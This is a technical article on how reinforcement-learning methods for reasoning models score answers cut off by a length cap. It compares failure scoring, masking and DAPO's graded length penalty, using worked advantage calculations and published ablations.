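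The match holds only if masking removes the cut-off answers from the mean and standard deviation as well as from the loss. If the code first computes the advantages with zero rewards for the cut-off answers and masks afterwards, the finished answers keep their distorted advantages of +1 and −1. The drift penalty also makes a small difference because it still acts on an answer whose advantage is zero, but Hugging Face sets this penalty to zero by default.

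Filling in the mean is cautious, but it rests on an assumption. The value of the prompt has two parts:

$$V(s_0) = P(\text{finish})\,\mathbb{E}[\,r \mid \text{finish}\,] + P(\text{cut off})\,\mathbb{E}[\,V(s_l) \mid \text{cut off}\,]$$

The mean score of the finished answers estimates the expected score only for answers that finish within the limit. Using it for the cut-off answers assumes that they would have the same expected score if allowed to finish. If answers tend to run long when the reasoning is confused, this estimate is too high. If hard but sound solutions take the most tokens, it may be too low. We can't tell from the final scores which is true, because the cut-off answers have none.

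The mean also gives every cut-off answer the same value. Suppose one of the two had reached the last line of a correct solution, with a continuation value of 0.95, while the other had wandered and was at 0.55. Their average is still 0.75, but their correct advantages would be +0.62 and −0.33. Using one number for both answers can't encourage one and discourage the other. To do that, the method would need an estimate that depends on each answer's text.

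If all eight answers hit the cap, there is no finished answer to average. Scoring them all as 0 makes every advantage zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) avoids some of this loss by putting several problems in one rollout. In its example with three problems, four rollouts run out of space after completing 0, 1, 2 and 1 correct answers. Their accuracy rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/3, so the rollout with two correct answers has an advantage of +1/3 before scaling and the rollout with none has −1/3. The rollouts can still be compared because some of them earned reward before they were cut off. This scoring still counts the unfinished problems as zero, and discarding all the truncated rollouts would discard their correct answers too.

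### Where the argument stops

As with the robots' time limits, a score of 0 is correct if the cap is part of the task. Then the −1 in the group of eight is the right advantage, and 0.75 is the success rate at a different task with a longer limit. The structural argument applies when the cap exists only for training.

Nor does the argument prove that the missing value is unobtainable. The half-written answer still exists, and one could sample continuations from it to see how often they succeed. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a critic to compute advantages from unfinished answers. The group comparison itself is no obstacle either, as Wen and colleagues demonstrated with a method that keeps the group and adds a critic. Their advantage is

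$$\hat{A}_i = v_i - \frac{1}{g}\sum_{j=1}^{g} v_j$$

where $g$ is the group size and $v_i$ is the real reward if answer $i$ is complete and the critic's estimate if it is not. Apart from the division by the standard deviation, this is the calculation that gave +0.15 in the group of eight.

Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on olympiad proofs. They took earlier rollouts, cut each at a random point, and sampled a group of continuations from there. On problems where the critic was accurate enough, most continuations stopped within 10,000 tokens, although a full rollout could use 50,000. The critic was the same network as the policy. It rated each partial proof from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, given the problem and, when available, a correct solution.

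The method reached a peak score of 20.57% on a test of olympiad-level proofs, compared with 18.50% for GRPO, and passed GRPO's peak using 2.5 times less computation to generate text. The comparison covers one small model and one training set, and the gain in peak score is only about two points. The method used the critic's estimates on a problem only after the policy had solved that problem at least once and the critic's recent errors, both overall and on that problem, had fallen below set thresholds. Until then, it ran every continuation to the end and used the real reward. Without the check on each problem, training levelled off early, which Wen and colleagues attribute to imprecise estimates on some problems.

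## Scoring cut-off answers as failures: what models learn about length

The usual score for a cut-off answer is 0, the same as for a wrong one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, write the rule out for a cap of $L$ tokens:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the first } L \text{ tokens contain a correct final answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Scoring cut-off answers as failures rewards the model for finishing in time. The model can do that by reasoning more concisely, leaving out steps it needed, or answering before it has worked the problem out. All three make answers shorter, so a fall in length alone does not show which one the model has learned.

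### Why a guess beats running out

Suppose the model is partway through a hard problem. If it stops and answers now, it is right with probability $p$. If it carries on, it finishes inside the cap with probability $f$, and an answer that finishes is right with probability $q$. Stopping has an expected score of $p$ and carrying on has an expected score of $fq$, so the model does better to stop whenever

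$$p > f q$$

With no cap, $f$ is 1, and continuing to reason is worthwhile as long as it improves the chance of being right. Near the cap, $f$ shrinks. If $q$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.1, an immediate guess with more than an 8% chance of being right is better than continuing. Once $f$ reaches 0, any guess with a nonzero chance is better. On easy problems, $f$ stays close to 1, so the incentive to guess early mostly affects problems that need long reasoning.

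Some reward rules score a cut-off answer below a wrong one. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for one that exceeds the limit. Continuing then has an expected reward of $fq - (1-f)$. With $f = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$, this is −0.1, so even an answer that is certain to be wrong scores better than continuing. Under the ordinary rule, a guess would need more than a 40% chance of being correct to beat continuing.

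Early guesses can be good. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) cut short the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a test drawn from the MATH problems, and prompted it to answer at once. With half of its reasoning, the model still solved about three-quarters of the problems it had solved with all of it, and with a quarter, it solved nearly half. Early guesses should succeed less often on harder tests. Answers on AIME, an American invitational math contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right.

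GRPO can only reinforce a guess that the model happens to sample. Suppose that seven answers in a group of eight hit the token cap and the eighth is a correct guess. The guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each, so GRPO strongly reinforces the guess. If all eight are cut off, every advantage is zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes such a run on Countdown, a number puzzle, where a cap of 256 tokens cut off every rollout and the reward stayed flat. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of rollouts hit it and the reward reached 2.96 out of about 3.

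The cap therefore has no direct effect on problems that the model never finishes in time, but it may affect them indirectly, because changes in answer length carry over between problems. *Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked problems that a model already solved on every attempt, for which GRPO's advantages are all zero. Answers to these problems still grew longer as the model trained on the others. A tendency to stop early could presumably spread in the same way.

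### Answer lengths before and after training

Short caps became popular because long rollouts take a lot of compute. In 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues released DeepScaleR, a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters. They estimated that copying DeepSeek-R1's training with a limit of 32,000 tokens or more would take at least 70,000 GPU-hours. They used 3,800 by starting with a cap of 8,000 tokens and raising it to 16,000 and then 24,000. *FastCuRL* (2025) examined the training logs and found that about 42% of outputs hit the cap in the 8,000-token stage. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose. It was 28.8% before training, and *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, a page for a later model from the same team, gives 33%, 38% and 43% for the three stages.

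DeepScaleR's answers also became much shorter. When Wu and colleagues tested it with a 32,768-token limit, it averaged 9,430 tokens on AIME 2024, compared with 15,498 for the model it started from. On MATH-500, the average fell from 5,483 to 3,102. Because these lengths come from the finished model, we can tell that its answers stayed shorter after the 8,000-token cap ended, but not how much of the shortening the cap caused.

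Hou and colleagues instead lowered the cap in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000, to shorten answers. They used GRPO with 16 answers per problem on 2,470 contest problems and stated the limit in the training prompt. They then tested each model with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

| Starting model | Average length, before → after | MATH-500 accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
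| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 → 3,574 | 82.9 → 83.2 | 29.4 → 27.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 5,914 → 3,370 | 88.5 → 86.9 | 40.3 → 36.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 → 4,494 | 95.1 → 93.8 | 78.8 → 72.5 |

The first model's answers became two-thirds shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. QwQ-32B, a larger model that had already been through reinforcement learning, lost 1.3 points on the easier test and 6.3 on the harder one. The cap can probably reduce accuracy more than these figures show, because at each stage Hou and colleagues ruled out checkpoints that had lost more than a tenth of their accuracy on earlier AIME problems. From the rest, they kept the one with the shortest answers.

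Lowering the cap in stages helped the two small models. DeepScaleR averaged 63.2% across four tests after staged training and 61.7% after training with a 2,000-token cap from the start. One likely reason is that a sudden drop in the cap leaves many groups with no finished answer to learn from. The models also did not learn a fixed limit, since the DeepSeek model still averaged 7,574 tokens on AIME after training with the 2,000-token cap from the start.

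In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found a worse result with plain GRPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a target length of 4,000 tokens and gave longer answers a score of 0. The model's answers grew shorter, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. At the start of training, all 16 answers scored 0 for nearly half of the prompts, mostly because they were too long. They first tried dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's, so that a group with one successful short answer and fifteen failures was no longer scaled by its own spread. With this change, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3 points higher than with plain GRPO.

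Answer length in that work also fell to about 2,000 tokens, well below the cap of 4,000. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to easy prompts, which grew to about 40% of the batch. When all 16 answers to a prompt are right, their advantage is zero, so the prompt can't push length down directly and can only leave fewer useful prompts in the batch. Replacing prompts that had uniform scores with newly sampled ones fixed the problem, and length then rose to use the available budget.

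The full method, DLER, adds looser clipping. Liu, Dong and colleagues report that it cuts length by over 70% with no loss of accuracy. Wu and colleagues re-tested the 7-billion-parameter version and found that it scored 50.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.1% for the original model, with no change in accuracy on MATH-500. They promote a rival method, but they tested both models with the same prompt and limit. The 1.5-billion-parameter version did better than its original on both tests.

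Answers also get shorter when nobody intends it. *PAEC* (2026) set a cap of 3,072 tokens only to save computation. About a tenth of answers hit the cap at the start of training, and fewer did later. *PAEC* acknowledges that the cap may create "an implicit selection pressure against excessively long generations".

Answers can also get longer under this scoring. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trains a trillion-parameter model, and its run with a cap of 32,000 tokens produced answers nearly twice as long as its run with a cap of 16,000, for little extra reward. Answers also kept getting longer on problems that the model had solved on its first attempt. Scoring cut-offs as failures evidently does not guarantee shorter answers when something else in the training favours length.

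### GRPO's discount on long failures

GRPO's objective weakens the penalty on cut-off answers because it averages over each answer's tokens before averaging over answers. Every token of answer $i$ therefore carries a weight of $\hat{A}_i / |o_i|$, where $|o_i|$ is the answer's length. Suppose a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens and a cut-off answer of 20,480 tokens both have an advantage of −1. Training pushes down each token of the wrong answer with a weight of 1/2,000 and each token of the cut-off answer with a weight of 1/20,480, about a tenth as much. Cut-off answers are always the longest in their group, so dividing by length always reduces their per-token penalty the most.

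Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, criticise GRPO for dividing each answer's loss by its length. This favours short answers among the right ones, because each of their tokens gets a bigger reward, and long answers among the wrong ones. They argue that this bias caused some of the growth in answer length that people had taken for improved reasoning.

The discount also weakens the incentive to guess. Let $m$ be the share of right answers in the group. A right answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-m)/m}$ and any other has $-\sqrt{m/(1-m)}$. Dividing these by length, and treating $m$ as fixed, a guess of $\ell$ tokens that is right with probability $p$ beats running to the cap $L$ only if

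$$p > m\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

Suppose the cap is 20,480 tokens and the model can guess after 2,000. If half the group is right, the guess needs a 45% chance of being correct to be better than a cut-off answer. If only one answer in eight is right, it needs 11%. Without dividing by length, any chance above zero would be enough. Dividing by length therefore discourages guessing on problems the model often solves, but does so much less on hard problems, where answers are most likely to hit the cap.

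To remove the bias, Liu, Chen and colleagues divide by a constant instead of the answer's length. They also drop the division by the standard deviation, and call the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH problems with each version. Answers kept growing under GRPO after the reward had begun to level off, but stopped growing under Dr. GRPO, which also produced substantially shorter wrong answers on the test sets. Because the two versions differ in both divisions, the comparison doesn't show how much the length term contributed. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides separate evidence from Countdown, where a simpler fine-tuning method with the same length scaling produced longer outputs when trained on right and wrong answers than when trained on right answers alone.

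Other measurements suggest that the effect is modest. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to 100 grade-school problems grew from 281 to 295 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO, while right ones stayed at 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that right and wrong answers roughly balance each other's influence under GRPO, so the bias matters little there, though it matters more in a variant called GSPO. The discount also failed to stop answers from getting shorter under a tight cap in the work by Liu, Dong and colleagues, whose GRPO objective includes the division by length. Using a critic doesn't remove the bias either, since Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division in all five popular PPO implementations they checked.

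Another remedy is token-level averaging, which divides the summed loss by the total number of tokens in the group. Every token with an advantage of −1 then gets the same weight, so the 20,480-token failure carries about ten times the total weight of the 2,000-token one. Long correct answers also gain weight. *Ring-Zero* used a token-level loss in early training and attributes the growth in length to it, so removing the discount on tokens in long answers can lengthen answers if most of the long ones are correct.

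### Concision, lost reasoning or early guessing

A model's average answer length can fall without any change in how the model reasons. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Song and Zheng, 2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model's right answers on AIME 2024 averaged 19,315 characters, its wrong answers 52,376, and all its answers 34,193, which implies that about 55% were right. If accuracy rose to 65% and right and wrong answers each stayed the same length, the overall average would still fall by about a tenth. Lengths need to be compared separately for right and wrong answers, or on the same problems.

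Length can also collapse for reasons unrelated to a cap. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used GRPO to train a model on a single example that gave a high reward to bare final answers. Average length fell from 510.7 tokens to 45.7 in 58 steps, and accuracy dropped afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that answers shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO and attributes this to rewarding only the final result. Showing that a cap caused the collapse requires a second run that differs only in having a longer cap.

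Wu and colleagues made such a comparison. Their method cuts off unusually long answers on problems that the model always solves, and they trained with caps of 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. The scores below come from tests that allowed 32,768 tokens, so a lower score reflects what the model learned rather than a lack of space.

| Model | Training cap | AIME 2024 length | AIME 2024 accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy |
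|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Before training | 13,088 | 55.1 | 92.2 |
| | 8,000 | 4,903 | 62.6 | 94.3 |
| | 4,000 | 2,958 | 54.8 | 93.4 |
| 32 billion parameters | Before training | 10,299 | 72.4 | 94.3 |
| | 8,000 | 4,151 | 73.2 | 95.0 |
| | 4,000 | 2,622 | 65.3 | 94.5 |

Accuracy under the shorter cap was nearly 8 points lower than under the 8,000-token cap on AIME 2024 at both model sizes, about 7 points lower on AIME 2025, and less than 1 point lower on MATH-500. This pattern is expected if the shorter cap removes reasoning that only hard problems need. Under the 8,000-token cap, answers on AIME 2024 shrank by 60% or more while accuracy rose, so the models did become more concise. Under the shorter cap, the 32-billion-parameter model lost ability, ending 7 points below where it started, while the smaller model only failed to improve on AIME 2024.

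The longer test limit matters because a score at the training cap depends on both a model's ability and its verbosity. DeepCoder-14B, a coding model from DeepScaleR's makers, scored 45.6% on a programming test with a 16,000-token limit, 57.9% with 32,000 and 60.6% with 64,000. Its training left cut-off answers out of the loss, which put little pressure on the model to keep its answers short. A model that has learned to stop early should gain much less from a higher limit.

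Accuracy by difficulty can't distinguish lost reasoning from early guessing, since both reduce accuracy most on hard problems. A better test for guessing is to force the original model to answer at the length the trained model uses. If training has only taught the model to stop sooner, the two should be about equally accurate. In Hou and colleagues' comparison, the trained models were more accurate than the originals at the same number of thinking tokens. On MATH-500, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model matched the original's accuracy with about half as many thinking tokens.

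The text of the answers supports the same reading. After training, words that mark hesitation and self-correction became much rarer, words that mark checking slightly rarer, and words that mark calculation slightly more common. Less checking may account for some of the lost accuracy on AIME, but Hou and colleagues counted the words only in the smallest model's answers to MATH-500, where little accuracy was lost.

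Scoring the supporting work separately from the answer can also expose guesses. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) did this for the task of finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. With a reward for the answer alone, responses quickly became short. Adding a reward for format kept them long, but the two models scored similarly on both the answer and the supporting sequence. The paper concludes that they relied on similar shortcuts, so the longer responses contained no more real reasoning than the short ones.

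Some shortening improves accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) trained models with length penalties of different strengths and found that a DeepSeek model did best with moderate ones. Answers that were too long or too short scored worse, and the paper checked that cut-offs during testing did not explain this.

### When failure is the right score

If the deployed model has the same length cap as in training, scoring a cut-off answer as a failure is accurate, and the model is right to guess when it nears the limit, just as the simulated Hopper robot is right to leap forward when its time is about to run out. The blogger kalomaze argues in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* that training should not filter out overlong or repetitive answers, because users don't filter them out. If an overlong answer is excluded, training does not discourage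 whatever made it too long.

The failure score may also be a fair estimate when the cap is only a training convenience. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found across six maths tests that longer answers were more often wrong, even among those that finished well inside the limit. Song and Zheng found the same on most individual problems. Cut-off answers may therefore have worse prospects than the finished ones in their group, in which case the failure score is right to rank them lower and wrong only about how much lower. This is only a tendency, though, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, warns that valid reasoning can get a score of 0 when the cap is too short. Some developers make this rare by setting a generous cap. Light-R1, one of the models in the survey, had a limit of 24,000 tokens, and its answers settled at about 9,000.

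*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) chose the same rule because it is simple, combining correctness and brevity in one score with no weight to tune. The most direct evidence for the rule comes from the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which compared scoring cut-off answers as failures with leaving them out of the update. When the Skywork team also left them out of the group's mean, accuracy among finished answers rose, but overall accuracy in training kept falling because more and more answers hit the cap. When cut-off answers were scored as failures, the model used far fewer tokens and kept its accuracy when tested with a higher cap.

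## DAPO: masking cut-off answers or penalising length by degrees

The Skywork team's alternative, leaving cut-off answers out of the update, became popular through *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University. DAPO modifies GRPO for long reasoning. The DAPO team trained Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 17,000 maths problems with whole-number answers, scoring each attempt +1 if it was right and −1 otherwise. With plain GRPO, the model reached only 30% on AIME 2024, and the team traced part of the problem to answers that hit the length cap. These answers received a punitive reward by default, so sound reasoning could lose points just for being long, which might confuse the model about whether the reasoning was valid.

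The paper calls this error reward noise, but it behaves more like a bias. Random noise averages out over many samples, but a punitive score for an unfinished answer can be too low and never too high, so more samples don't cancel the error. DAPO offers two remedies, neither of which estimates how the answer would have ended.

### Overlong Filtering and Soft Overlong Punishment

Overlong Filtering masks every answer that reaches the length cap, so none of its tokens contributes to the loss. The DAPO team found that this made training much more stable and raised accuracy.

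Soft Overlong Punishment keeps the long answers in the loss and adds a penalty that grows with length. For an answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, the penalty is

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the length cap and $L_{\text{cache}}$ is the width of the penalty zone just below it. Training adds this figure to the score for correctness. DAPO uses a cap of 20,480 tokens and a penalty zone of 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. At 18,432 tokens, the answer is halfway through the zone and the penalty is (16,384 − 18,432)/4,096 = −0.5. A right answer of that length earns 0.5 instead of 1.

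| Length of answer | Penalty | Total if right | Total if wrong or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 tokens | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 17,408 tokens | −0.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| 18,432 tokens | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 tokens | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Inside the zone, another 1,024 tokens of reasoning lowers the score by 0.25 points, while turning a wrong answer into a right one raises it by 2. The extra reasoning therefore raises the expected score only if it increases the chance of being right by more than 12.5 percentage points. When right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, as in most of the earlier examples, that threshold doubles to 25 percentage points, and a right answer that finishes exactly at the cap scores no more than a short wrong one. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to the company's own implementation, avoids this by rescaling scores from the range 0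 to 1 to the range −1 to 1.

The graded penalty does not remove the error that the DAPO team diagnosed. Without it, a right answer that just fits under the cap earns +1, and one that loses its last line to the cap earns −1. With it, they earn 0 and −2, so the gap is still two points, and the unfinished answer now scores below a short wrong one. If the six finished answers in the earlier group of eight are all shorter than 16,384 tokens, the four right answers earn +1, the two wrong ones −1 and the two cut-off ones −2, which gives advantages of +0.96, −0.58 and −1.35. The cut-off answers had an advantage of −1 under plain failure scoring, so the graded penalty pushes them down harder.

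The gain must come from earlier in the answer, before anything is cut off. A right answer of 18,000 tokens scores below a right answer of 12,000, so training favours finishing sooner. If the model learns to stay under 16,384 tokens, few answers reach the cap and the two-point gap rarely matters. The penalty thus makes cut-offs rarer without making their scores more accurate, but it also leaves the model with a lasting bias towards shorter answers.

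### What the ablation measures

DAPO makes three other changes. Clip-Higher raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability. The token-level loss gives every token equal weight, however long its answer is. Dynamic sampling discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples new prompts until the batch is full. The DAPO team added the changes one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

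The last column of the table comes from verl's *Recipe* (2025), the guide to running DAPO in verl, the open-source library the DAPO team built it on. Two members of that team wrote the verl implementation and ran its experiments.

| Changes so far | *DAPO* | Later runs in verl |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + Overlong Filtering | 36 | |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 | |
| + Soft Overlong Punishment | 41 | 44 |
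| + Token-level loss | 42 | 50 |
| + Dynamic sampling | 50 | 52 |

These scores are useful for comparing methods, but they were far from the best possible on this test. QwQ-32B, a model of the same size, scored 78.8 in Hou and colleagues' work before they trained it.

Filtering appears to add six points, the second-largest gain among the changes the paper tests. But it was added first, so its gain includes any benefit it shares with later changes. For example, the graded penalty keeps answers away from the cap, so filtering would have had fewer answers to mask if the penalty had been added first. The paper reports one score per change and no repeated runs, and six points is only about two of the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

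A more serious difficulty is that, according to the verl guide, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without Overlong Filtering because it overlaps with the graded penalty. The table therefore can't be a running total in which every change stays in place, and it doesn't show how much of the final 50 depends on masking. The verl recipe doesn't implement filtering, and its run with only Clip-Higher and the graded penalty reached 44, three points above the paper's figure for those two changes plus filtering. That run used different hardware and older software than the other two, so the difference may not mean much, but masking was clearly not needed to reach 41.

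The gain from each change also differs in the later runs. The token-level loss added one point in the paper and six in verl, while dynamic sampling added eight in the paper and two in verl. Because gains can vary this much between two sets of runs by the same team, the six points for filtering are a weak basis for adopting it.

Software libraries differ on whether they treat masking as part of DAPO. NVIDIA lists the graded penalty among DAPO's features, but not masking. Hugging Face's training library, TRL, offers masking as an option, off by default, to keep cut-off answers from being "incorrectly penalized", and cites DAPO in support. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* gives a configuration for reproducing DAPO that turns on both masking and the graded penalty but leaves out dynamic sampling, which TRL does not support. Two groups can therefore both report results for DAPO after treating cut-off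 answers differently.

### What masking teaches

A masked answer contributes nothing to the gradient, but the other answers in its group still do. When training makes wrong answers less likely, it shifts probability to other answers, which can include ones that run past the cap.

One can work out how much. Let $p_R$, $p_W$ and $p_C$ be the probabilities that an attempt ends right, ends wrong or hits the cap, and let $b$ be the baseline. With scores of 1 and 0, and without dividing by the standard deviation, the expected update from the finished answers is

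$$(1-b)\,\nabla p_R - b\,\nabla p_W = \nabla p_R + b\,\nabla p_C$$

The two sides are equal because the three probabilities add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero. The right-hand side is also the update from scoring right answers 1, wrong answers 0 and cut-off answers $b$. Masking therefore has the same effect on average as scoring every cut-off answer at the baseline, which is higher than the score for a wrong answer and lower than the score for a right one.

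Masking changes the incentive to guess. When cut-off answers count as failures, a model that is certain to run out of space does better to guess, however poor the guess. Under masking, guessing is better than running out only if the guess's chance of being right is greater than $b$. If the chance is lower, the model does better to keep writing until it reaches the cap.

The value of $b$ depends on when the code applies the mask. In the group of eight, if the code masks after computing the advantages, $b$ stays at 0.5 and the right and wrong answers keep advantages of +1 and −1. The four right and two wrong answers then sum to +2, so the finished answers get a net push upwards. If the code recomputes the advantages over only the six finished answers, $b$ rises to 0.67 and the advantages become +0.71 and −1.41, which sum to zero across the six. A guess then needs a 67% chance of being right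 to beat running out, compared with 50% when the mask comes last.

Recomputing the baseline removes all pressure to finish. The baseline is then the share of finished answers that are right, $p_R/(p_R + p_W)$, and the update above is in the direction that raises this share, which doesn't depend on how many answers finish. A model can therefore improve by getting more problems right, or by running out of space on attempts that would have ended wrong. The Skywork team's result looks like the second, since accuracy rose only among the answers that finished.

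The difference between the two versions is largest in lopsided groups. Suppose six of the eight answers are right and two are cut off. If the code applies the mask last, each right answer has an advantage of +0.58, which mostly trains the model to finish. If it recomputes the baseline from the six remaining answers, their scores are all equal and the group contributes nothing to training. If one answer is right and the other seven are cut off, the right answer gets +2.65 with the mask last, but zero with a recomputed baseline because there is no other answer to compare it with.

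Combining masking with the graded penalty, as Hugging Face's configuration does, lets a long wrong answer escape the penalty by not finishing. A wrong answer that finishes at 20,000 tokens earns −1.88, and training strongly reduces its probability, but if it runs on to the 20,480-token cap, the mask removes its penalty.

### The objection to masking

The calculation supports part of kalomaze's case against masking, which kalomaze calls "the absence of pressure". The graded penalty puts pressure on length because it favours short correct answers over long correct ones. kalomaze therefore rejects verl's description of the two remedies as overlapping, and points out that many public versions of DAPO keep the mask but omit the penalty.

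The blogger kalomaze's criticism of the baseline is less convincing. The objection is that DAPO computes advantages before masking, so cut-off answers count in the baseline but contribute nothing to the loss. This is inconsistent and distorts the advantages of the finished answers. But the distortion favours finishing, and correcting it would worsen the problem that most worries kalomaze.

kalomaze also argues that masking biases training against hard problems, because they tend to need longer answers. *Sample More to Think Less* (2025), which proposes a method for shortening answers, has data that bear on this. It sorts the answers of a GRPO-trained model into quarters by length, with the average length and the accuracy of each quarter.

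| Problems | | Shortest quarter | Second | Third | Longest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Average length | 12,719 | 16,292 | 19,846 | 23,834 |
| | Accuracy | 83% | 85% | 65% | 60% |
| Very hard | Average length | 16,728 | 22,026 | 25,309 | 27,462 |
| | Accuracy | 33% | 31% | 25% | 17% |

A cap of about 20,000 tokens would cut off most of the longest quarter of rollouts on hard problems, and most of the longest three quarters on very hard ones. Masking the cut-off rollouts would therefore discard far more of the model's work on very hard problems and leave its shortest attempts.

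The same figures are evidence against scoring cut-off answers as failures, a practice kalomaze considers acceptable. On hard problems, the longest quarter of answers was right 60% of the time, and the other three quarters averaged 78%. Masking with a recomputed baseline would in effect score the longest answers at 0.78, which is 0.18 too high, while failure scoring would be 0.60 too low. On very hard problems, the three longer quarters averaged 24% and the shortest 33%, so masking the longer three would score them 0.09 too high and failure scoring 0.24 too low. In general, masking is more accurate than failure scoring whenever cut-off answers would have succeeded more than half as often as finished ones.

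These figures pool many problems, so they don't show how long and short answers to the same problem compare, and a different model might benefit less from writing longer answers. They also matter only if the cap applies only during training. kalomaze assumes that users face the same limit as the model did in training, in which case the long answers really are failures. For a training-only cap, masking gives a better estimate of the missing score, but it still loses most of the examples of how to solve the hardest problems.

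### Open-R1

kalomaze's cautionary tale is Open-R1, Hugging Face's public attempt to reproduce DeepSeek-R1. In the project's discussion forum, lewtun (2025), in *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*, kept a log of the experiments. Early in April 2025, plain GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model was unstable, and answer lengths exploded partway through. lewtun suspected the cut-off answers, as the DAPO team had, and tried masking them.

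The test used four policy updates on each batch of rollouts, a setting that had been unstable before but became mostly stable with masking. By 11 April, lewtun was calling the mask "essential to stability". Four updates per batch sped up training by about half, but the share of cut-off answers grew to about 10% before declining, and the model wrote gibberish on some prompts.

In one logged example, the model works through four clear steps of a puzzle about dwarves and teacups, then breaks into an endless string of hyphenated words in the middle of its conclusion. This answer has no chance of succeeding, so it should score 0, but the mask leaves it unpenalised. The example is the clearest evidence for kalomaze's argument about missing pressure. The mask kept runaway answers from destabilising training but did not teach the model to stop writing them.

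In a run with masking on about 20,000 problems, the training reward kept rising, but scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 rose at first and then fell. kalomaze suspects the mask caused the drop, reasoning that a model that never learns from its long answers should get worse at hard problems. lewtun's log gives two other possible explanations, that the training problems were too easy or too unlike the tests.

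The follow-up experiments support lewtun's view. Removing the easier problems from the training set improved the test scores and reduced the decline, even though answers were longer on the harder sets. Training on DAPO's own problems raised both the reward and the test scores. If these runs kept the mask, as lewtun's recommendations suggest, masking alone does not cause the decline. If excluding long answers were the main fault, the harder problems, with their longer answers, should have made the decline worse.

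The Open-R1 team later settled on a third explanation, batch size. In a passage kalomaze quotes, they reported that the decline disappeared when they raised the number of prompts per batch from 32 to 128. kalomaze reads their graphs differently. On one set of problems, the run with a batch size of 64 declined and the run with 128 had not yet declined. On another, the run with 32 declined, the run with 64 did not, and the run with 128 seemed to be starting to. If batch size alone explained the decline, 128 should have done at least as well as 64.

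kalomaze concedes that there are too many confounding factors to prove that masking was to blame. What the log lacks is a pair of runs that differ only in the mask and are compared on test problems. lewtun's direct comparison of masked and unmasked training looked at stability, and the later experiments changed the problems or the batch size. Open-R1 is good evidence that masking can stabilise an aggressive training setup, and it leaves open whether masking harms the finished model.

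### DeepCoder and longer caps

DeepCoder-14B is the most commonly cited success for masking. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained this coding model on 24,000 programming problems, capping answers at 16,000 tokens and raising the cap to 32,000 at step 180. They masked cut-off answers throughout to avoid penalising the model for "thoughtful but lengthy outputs", as they told VentureBeat in *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*. *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, the model's description page, credits masking for the model's ability to use 64,000 tokens in testing after training with at most 32,000.

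The model's score on the programming test LiveCodeBench rises by almost three points when the limit goes from 32,000 tokens to 64,000. According to The Decoder, the model it started from does not improve in the same way with a longer limit, and the average answer grew from about 8,000 tokens to more than 17,000 during training.

The answers grew so long that the model did worse under a tight limit. At the end of the first stage, it scored 54% with a limit of 16,000 tokens. The finished model scores 45.6% with the same limit, because many of its solutions no longer fit. The answers of Luo and colleagues' earlier model, DeepScaleR, became shorter in training that counted cut-offs as failures. The projects differ in subject, model size, caps and several details of the algorithm, so the contrast is only suggestive, but masking would be expected to lengthen answers and failure scoring to shorten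 them.

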